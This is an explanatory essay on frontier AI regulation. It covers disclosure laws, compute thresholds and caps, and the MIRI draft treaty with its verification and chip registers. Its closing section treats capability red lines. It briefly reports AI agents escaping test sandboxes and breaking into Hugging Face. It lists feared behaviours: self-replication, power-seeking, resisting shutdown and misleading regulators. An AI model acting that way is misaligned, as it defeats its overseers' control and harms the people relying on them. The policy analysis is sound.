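# Why frontier AI laws contain no compute caps or capability red lines

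## How do a disclosure duty, a compute cap and a capability red line differ?

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. California enacted the first American one, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois approved Senate Bill 315 in 2026. All three are disclosure laws. They mainly require companies to publish a plan for managing severe risks, report on new models, and notify the state of serious incidents. None of them limits how much computing power a company may use to train a model or bans models that have a particular ability.

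Scientists and campaigners have asked for such limits. Why are the limits missing from the laws that passed, and does passing a disclosure law first make a limit harder to pass later?

The case for starting with disclosure is that it produces evidence on which stricter rules could rest. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence base for future regulation. The worry is lock-in, in which an early policy choice makes later alternatives harder or less likely to adopt. This can happen through preemption, when a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one. Congress could, for instance, make a disclosure rule the national standard and bar the states from going further. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes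 a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### Training compute

Training a model means running it over a large body of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (roughly, additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point). One NVIDIA A100, an AI chip, running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the state laws, would take more than half a million of these chips running for a week.

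The legal thresholds count total operations, measured in FLOP. People often confuse this unit with FLOP per second (usually written FLOPS), which measures how fast a chip works. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of state and EU rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expands the unit in the thresholds as operations per second. Because the thresholds count total operations, a slow cluster will also cross them if it runs for long enough.

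Legislators care about training compute mostly because it can be estimated early. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, whereas a developer can estimate the compute before a run begins. Compute also tracks ability reasonably well. Researchers have found scaling laws that link more training compute to lower prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. A company that rents out the chips can also verify the amount of compute used without learning the model's secrets. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is the best first filter available for finding models that deserve a closer look. They also think it should generally be used only for that purpose, because it is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk.

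Training compute has also become a weaker proxy for capability. Better algorithms reach a given capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that a model gains capability when it uses more compute to answer, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, and training thresholds don't measure that gain. A threshold used as a filter can remain partly effective, because a regulator can lower it or, as in the EU, designate a smaller model directly. A compute cap looks more vulnerable, because a developer could lawfully stay under it and keep gaining capability.

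### Frontier models and safety frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its day. The state laws define it as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, counts later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) as well as the original run, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute figure. This lets the definition change with the technology but presumably leaves a company less certain whether a rule applies to it. Outsiders can identify few models above the state laws' threshold. In May 2026 CSIS found three in the database of Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates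 training compute from public information: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5.

The disclosure laws centre on the safety framework, a developer's own document setting out which severe risks it tests for, at what level it acts, and what it then does. Companies were writing these before any law required them, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025. Some frameworks contain a self-set limit, a level of risk or capability at which the developer promises to stop or add safeguards. Naver, the South Korean internet company, commits not to deploy systems that it rates high-risk. Magic, an AI developer, promises that if a model crosses its thresholds it will run further tests and add protections, or halt development. These promises can be strict on paper, but the company that makes them also picks the tests, interprets the results and can revise the document. Bengio and colleagues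 found no standardised outside audits of whether companies keep their promises.

### A scale of strictness

Governments could go much further than requiring publication. The table below orders the options roughly by how much each leaves to the developer's judgement. The New York example is based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, which compares the California law with the New York bill as it stood in autumn 2025. The last three examples are proposals from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025; a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It; and a white paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

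| Step | What the rule does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Makes the developer's safety framework and model reports public | California's SB 53 |
| Duty to follow one's own plan | Turns the developer's published promises into obligations | SB 53 again: a large developer must "comply with" its framework |
| Outside audit | Has an independent party check the developer's work | Illinois SB 315 makes third-party evaluation compulsory |
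| Government-set standard | Lets the state fix what counts as safe enough | US aviation: failures that prevent safe flight, at most one per billion flight-hours |
| Deployment ban | Forbids release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm | New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025 |
| Blocking power | Lets a public authority stop or withdraw a particular model, with or without a licensing system | The US export-control directive of June 2026 that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models |
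| Capability red line | Forbids any AI system to have a named ability or show a named behaviour, whatever its developer's safeguards | A ban on systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation |
| Compute cap | Sets an amount of training compute that no one may exceed | The draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP |
| Moratorium | Halts a kind of development for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met | The white paper's pause, which a compute threshold would trigger |

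The order is only a rule of thumb, since a very high cap would constrain nobody, while a demanding auditor could delay a release for months. Moving down the table changes who decides what is safe enough. At the top, the developer decides and tells the public. In the middle rows, a regulator, an auditor or a court can disagree with the developer about a particular model. With a red line, a cap or a moratorium, the drafters decide in advance, and a developer with good safeguards is exempt only if they wrote in an exemption.

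This section uses an example from aviation because AI has no limit as exact. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit on the probability of harm would in principle be the ideal test of whether a model may go ahead, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base that decision on. For now, they recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability tests and use compute only to pick out the models that need testing.

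In the table, "moratorium" means a halt to AI development. In American AI politics, the word can also mean a halt to state AI legislation, such as the ten-year moratorium that Congress considered and then dropped in 2025.

### A threshold is not a cap

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. It forbids nothing by itself, but it looks like a cap because both are written in FLOP. In California, crossing 10^26 FLOP triggers reporting duties. The draft treaty's cap would ban anyone from using more than 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold.

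California's law does not apply to a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks it found. The treaty would make the same run illegal because it uses twenty times the compute allowed.

### One training run under each rule

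The rules differ more for a larger run. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the run took 246 million NVIDIA H100 chip-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. These estimates are very uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague. Suppose a company with ample revenue set out to repeat a run of that size.

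Under a duty to publish, the run goes ahead. It is five times over California's threshold, but the developer has the same duties as it would just above the threshold. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model. It must also follow its own plan, but that duty can legally force it to stop only if the plan includes a promise to stop at a certain test result. An outside audit adds a second check, but it can't stop anything unless the law attaches consequences to a bad finding.

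A legislature could write a government-set standard to apply at any stage. The New York deployment ban applied at release, so the developer could spend its $490 million, discover that the model posed an unreasonable risk, and be unable to release it lawfully. It could then add safeguards and argue that the remaining risk was reasonable. Under a blocking power, the outcome depends on whether an official chooses to act, which the developer may not know until late.

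A capability red line applies regardless of the size of the training run. If the forbidden ability is self-replication, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP is lawful as long as it cannot copy itself, while a much smaller model that can copy itself is unlawful. A developer cannot tell from the training plan what abilities a model will have, so it would have to test the model during training and be ready to abandon a very expensive model partway through.

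Under the draft treaty's cap, the run is illegal before it starts because it is 500 times over the ceiling, however harmless the finished model might have been. The developer could lawfully use about half a million chip-hours, worth around $1 million, if Epoch AI's figures are scaled down in proportion. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in about five hours. A moratorium on frontier training would also stop the run, though perhaps only for a time. If the moratorium covered only models more capable than existing ones, people could dispute whether another run of Grok 4's size counted.

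### Three meanings of "red line"

"Red line" is the least precise of the three terms. The Global Call defines AI red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, but then explains "behaviors" as what AI systems *can* do, which describes capabilities. Fast Company (2025), in an article on the campaign, also grouped behaviours with capabilities, while distinguishing the campaign's narrow prohibitions from a blanket moratorium. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), an account of a closed discussion among 76 experts in London, lists uses, behaviours and capabilities separately. This division is more useful because each kind of prohibition needs a different law.

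A ban on a use restricts what people may do with an AI system, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or using it for social scoring. An enforcer looks at what the user did, and the model can stay on the market for all other uses. The AI Act already bans some uses of AI in this way.

A forbidden behaviour is something a system must not do in operation. The experts in London discussed banning AI systems from coordinating with one another through hidden codes and from encouraging self-harm. A developer can use training and filters to comply with such a rule, but it still breaks the rule if the behaviour occurs anyway.

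A ban on a capability covers what a system could do if someone got past its safeguards. In the London group's example, a developer could not publicly release a system that had shown it could shift beliefs on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large share of its users. Adding filters does not satisfy such a ban. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would breach it even if the model refused every request, although it would comply with a ban on the behaviour.

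A "capability red line", as in the table, covers both of these rules about systems and leaves out rules about uses. The gap between behaviour and capability matters in practice because safeguards do fail. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes still extract harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Company frameworks mostly treat a dangerous capability as a reason to add protection, and even the strictest tend to be conditional. OpenAI's framework, which the Global Call for AI Red Lines cites as a red line already in operation, calls for a halt to further development at a critical level of cyber-offence ability, but only until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

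## How would a cap on training compute work?

Besides setting a number, a compute cap requires somebody to define what counts towards it, check that nobody exceeds it, and decide when to change it. The first well-known call to halt frontier training settled none of this. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly, but the major labs carried on training. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so an outsider could hardly have told whether a new training run used more.

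Proposals with specific numbers followed within the year. *Taking control* (2023) recommended that the United States and the United Kingdom adopt national caps immediately, and that the first country to do so draft a treaty for the others. Miotti (2023) proposed such a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States that joined would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The ban would cover developing, possessing or using such systems, whether civilian or military. Miotti expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed to train dangerous systems, so the parties would review the limit at least once a year, expecting to lower it.

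The enforcement provisions are less detailed. States would report their own "large concentrations" of advanced chips, a phrase the treaty does not define, and would negotiate later over an agency to verify the reports. Miotti also defined FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Modern training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, so on a literal reading most of a training run would not count toward the cap.

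### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a proposal that supplied much of the missing detail. MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with a commentary on each, and keeps the 10^24 ceiling. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the rules.

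The agreement has three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training. This usually means the training that follows a model's first long run over a large body of text, such as practice on problems that a computer can grade. The agreement also counts any further training of a model that existed before it came into force.
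- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it first and wait for approval.

For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would give the Technical Body access to all the training code and data, and an estimate of the compute required. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both sides would have to approve the run. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. The Technical Body could also exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and let some of them exceed the 10^24 ceiling under supervision.

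Scher and colleagues closed the gap in Miotti's unit by counting either the actual operations, in whatever number format the developer uses, or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Their definition of training covers every process that adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers), including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

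MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls the 10^24 FLOP threshold a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute, using the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. The team would rather limit capabilities directly, but a model's capabilities become clear only after training. So they chose a figure well below the frontier and left the coalition free to change it.

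### What fits under the ceiling

A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from two steps. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

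Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, roughly the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about six times the compute the cap allows. To comply, a developer could keep the model the same size and cut the data to about 2.4 trillion tokens, or keep the data and shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on all 15 trillion tokens would use 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap.

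The formula works best for pretraining, the first long training run over text. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the attempts the model learns from, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count those operations. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has such ambiguities.

### Why the register starts at sixteen chips

A developer could lie about the size of a run, so Scher and colleagues would also regulate the chips. Any set of chips that are connected or kept in the same place, and that together have more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s, would have to be in a declared facility that is open to inspection. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, more than a hobbyist is likely to spend.

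The choice of 16 follows from the training limits. NVIDIA's H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its rated speed. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that:

16 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that speed, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years. Reaching 10^22 takes about 18 days.

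| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | Example of a run that size | Time on 16 H100s at 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report and approval required above this | 1 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training above this | An existing 70-billion-parameter model, 240 billion further tokens | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training above this | 11 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 5 years |

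Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days for the reporting line and two years for the cap, because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. On either set of assumptions, the owner of an unregistered cluster could secretly cross the reporting line within weeks but would need years to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of secret runs above the reporting line because they think a run that 16 chips can finish in a realistic time is probably small enough to tolerate.

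Governments would have 120 days to find the larger clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and give the Technical Body a register of every chip's type and location. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work. New chips would go onto the register at the factory, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

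### The research ban

The most contentious part of the agreement would restrict research. Governments would control or ban work on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips or ways to make them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where former AI researchers now work, and place auditors inside organisations whose projects look close to restricted research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 research staff, which they think is few enough to make this oversight feasible.

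They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but include the restriction because a training cap alone would let models keep improving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that a compute limit by itself would not pause AI development, even if governments set it below the amount developers commonly use.

### Models that already exceed the cap

Some objections to a cap are only about its level or its exemptions. One is that some existing models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Anyone can download two of these, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

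Under Miotti's treaty, governments would have to stop people possessing such models, which looks hopeless once thousands of copies are in circulation. The MIRI draft lets people keep using them and limits only further training, to 10^23 FLOP. This is workable, but the articles do not say whether several post-training runs on one model count together toward the limit. If they don't, a developer could request permission for one run after another, each just under the limit, and the inspectors' power to refuse would be the only safeguard.

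Companies that already owned very large models would also keep an advantage that no newcomer could lawfully match. The coalition could reduce that advantage by taxing, licensing or withdrawing the old models, but the draft includes none of these measures. Governments have set limits below existing levels before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Finke counts that treaty as a relative success, although several parties eventually broke its terms or spirit and Japan gave notice to end it.

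### Algorithmic progress

A fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the 10^24 limit a year from now would match today's 3 × 10^24 models. One trained at the limit 4.2 years from now would match today's 10^26 models, the level of training compute at which the American state laws begin to apply.

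The coalition could lower the cap by two-thirds every year to compensate. But after the same 4.2 years, the cap would be 10^22 FLOP, which an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s can reach in 18 days. If its owner ran it for a full year, the cluster could do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to reach the cap after only roughly a year and a half of reductions. The coalition could then lower the size limit for unregistered clusters, perhaps to 8 chips, an option Scher and colleagues consider. But small clusters are harder to find, and they warn that continued progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Lowering the limits therefore only delays the problem, for a time that depends on the rate of progress.

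That rate is in dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates close to the one Scher and colleagues use: compute requirements halve about every eight months, fall about fourfold a year, or fall about threefold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match a capability somebody has already reached might fall much faster, by sixtyfold a year. That is the relevant rate for a cap, since the worry is that a small developer will repeat what a large one did earlier. A commenter there thought sixtyfold too high, but found falls of 16- to 26-fold a year reasonable for the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. At those rates, the hundredfold fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would take less than two years.

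Newer evidence suggests that the pace can also change abruptly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is a model's first long training run over text, and the loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

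A cap would not necessarily wear down seven times as fast now, because the chart follows OpenAI's models by release date without holding training compute constant, and a cap would have blocked any improvement that came from larger runs. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. If so, part of the acceleration is catch-up and may not last. The data cover only one company's models, tested on that company's own code, but they moved sharply within a few months. A coalition that lowered its cap once a year, on a schedule drawn from the 2022–2025 trend, could fall well behind.

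Better data can also make a cap less effective. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public model designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A ban that covered only algorithms could miss most of such a gain. MIRI's agreement addresses this only partly. It regulates data curation as one of its covered methods, and inspectors would see the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but a developer below that level could still use a better dataset.

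If the two gains in the same experiment multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, which is slower than the usual estimates. The runs used a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the cap allows, and scale seems to matter. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many past improvements helped more at larger amounts of compute, and *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports the same pattern for 2012–2023. A low cap might therefore lose its effect more slowly than frontier trends suggest. Forethought also sees moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would not work without limits on compute, which suggests that a cap and a research ban depend on each other about equally.

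With ordinary progress, an adjustable cap could work at first, but eventually any cap would fail without a research ban. A sudden breakthrough would be worse, because the coalition might get little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. They concede that the agreement would not survive a successful new approach to AI that needed far less compute. Adjusting the cap would not help then, because the dangerous training runs would be too small for inspectors to find.

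### Limiting loss instead of compute

More recent proposals do not specify the level of a cap. Finke discusses how to end a compute cap but does not recommend a level for one. In the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the growth limits in the draft SAFE AI Act belong to a separate, domestic debate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the newest proposal from the companies, in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements instead of compute. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

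Loss has one clear advantage over FLOP because it reflects improvements that a better algorithm or dataset produces from the same compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who prefers loss for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

A limit on pretraining loss would also miss gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A cap on total training compute can cover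 it, and the MIRI draft would count the compute it uses as training.

Loss would also be harder for a rival state to check. An inspector can count chips without seeing a model, but measuring loss requires access to the model and a test set that its developer has not trained on. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would set the limit themselves, so it would belong with the safety frameworks rather than the treaties.

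### Running models and copying them

A training cap, like a training threshold, does not count the compute people use to run a finished model. Scher and colleagues knew this when they wrote the agreement. They argued that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running, so the coalition could concentrate on preventing more capable ones. If someone had already trained a model that was dangerous to run, they wrote, governments would also need to control its use, which would be more invasive.

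Their answer has quickly become dated. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI itself contributing to them. If existing models can do that research, they could continue it under a cap on new training. Some of the agreement's provisions are relevant, since inspectors would monitor what registered chips were doing and the research ban would apply to work done with AI. But inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary use in a data centre serving millions of customers, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard such monitoring would be. No training limit would solve this problem, and it gets harder with each model that developers finish before a cap takes effect.

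Distillation is a narrower gap. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, and the student gains some of the teacher's ability for much less compute. Only the student's training would clearly count towards the limit, because the teacher does not change while it produces the examples. None of the agreement's articles mentions distillation by name. Inspectors would see the training data for a student above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse approval, but they would not check smaller runs. By the formula above, a developer could further train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens from a stronger model and stay under 10^22 FLOP. The coalition could restrict where training data may come from, or add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, but it would still struggle to detect small runs.

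### Verification between rivals

Neither the United States nor China would accept a cap without a way to check that the other was complying. Scher and colleagues think the physical scale of AI training makes checking feasible. This is convincing for the largest sites, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s takes up a lot of land and draws a lot of power. They think intelligence services can probably also find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

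At 40% use, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in 29 days. A state that wanted to break the limit by a small margin would therefore need a site of about that size, which the authors are unsure inspectors could find. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same site about eight years, so a higher cap would be much easier to verify. MIRI recognises this trade-off but chose the lower cap because it worries more about setting the limit too high.

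Tracking the supply of chips would help enforce the cap. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. But China's own supply chain is growing, and chips bought before the agreement would be harder to trace than new ones. The coalition would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

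At declared sites, inspectors could measure power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the work operators had declared. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training a model needs much faster connections than running one. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. The paper calls for on-site inspectors because it considers today's chips not secure enough to monitor remotely, and it estimates that good built-in controls will take another two to five years.

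The draft allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still rely on its spies and, as a last resort, on what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks on a data centre to military strikes. This veto is a serious weakness in the case that matters most, although the drafters could fix it by removing the inspected country's vote.

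The difficulty of verification therefore limits how low a cap can usefully be set, but it does not rule out every cap. If either of the two powers refused to admit inspectors, however, a cap at any level would depend on intelligence gathering and threats. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to agree to such a deal.

### Who may change the number

In the MIRI draft, the head of the Technical Body can change the training limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change needs the Executive Council's approval to last beyond 30 days. Either the United States or China can veto it, so neither can raise the cap alone. The draft describes this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules.

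Either power could also veto a reduction in the cap. If algorithms keep improving, models will need less compute to reach the same capability, so the coalition will have to lower the cap to keep that capability out of reach. If either power blocked the reduction, the cap would return to its old level after 30 days and become less effective as algorithms improved. A cap that fell automatically each year unless both powers agreed to stop it would avoid this, though it could forbid harmless models if progress slowed. Miotti's treaty would let a future agency adjust the thresholds, but leaves the agency's voting rules to later negotiation.

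Someone has to decide when AI has become safe enough to raise or end a cap. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, and its authors think the halt might need to last for decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a record of success over several years in alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable.

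Finke would make the commitment shorter and easier to leave. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If governments could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. Governments might find this agreement easier to sign, but it does not include a research ban. If training efficiency tripled each year, after five years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit models as capable as those that took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

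## What would capability red lines forbid, and how have governments answered the calls for them?

MIRI settled for limiting compute, though its team would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. Hundreds of scientists, executives and former political leaders have asked governments for roughly that kind of capability limit. Governments discussed AI risk over the following year but did not agree to one.

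### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting in New York. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley ran the campaign. Their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories. The totals have since passed 300 people and 90 organisations.

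The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who proposed limits based on pretraining loss, also signed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, signed too, so at least one legislator who wrote a disclosure law also wanted prohibitions.

The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make it operational, with robust enforcement. They did not say which lines. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines give examples but endorse none of them, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Six of the examples concern uses, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. The other four concern AI systems themselves:

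| Subject | What the example would forbid | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Release |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Systems that help people develop such weapons | Deployment |
| Self-replication | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | Development and deployment |
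| Termination | Systems that people could not shut down at once after losing control of them | Development |

The stage at which a red line applies makes a large difference, because only the last two examples would stop a company from building a model. Under the first two, it could build a model able to help design a pathogen and keep it for internal use. Those red lines would therefore miss some dangers that arise before release. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their sealed-off test environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

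Leaving the list open probably made the Global Call easier to sign, since people who disagree about autonomous weapons can still agree that some lines should exist. It also lets a government endorse the whole appeal without accepting any restriction.

The organisers are more definite about enforcement. They suggest a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance. They suggest building on existing bans on certain uses of AI, such as those in the EU's AI Act, and on promises companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

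### The Beijing red lines and the Statement on Superintelligence

A more specific list already existed. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed the resulting statement. Under its five red lines, no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
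- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

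The second line restricts behaviour, while the others mostly restrict capability. The scientists also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so that regulators would know which models to examine.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. This would be a moratorium, whereas the bill that Barrett (2026) describes in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* would permanently ban such development in the United States.

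The signatories did not say how to establish that either condition held. Scientific consensus could be measured by a vote of a UN panel, a survey of researchers or the absence of prominent dissent, and these tests might produce different results. Public buy-in could be measured by an opinion poll in one country or referendums in many.

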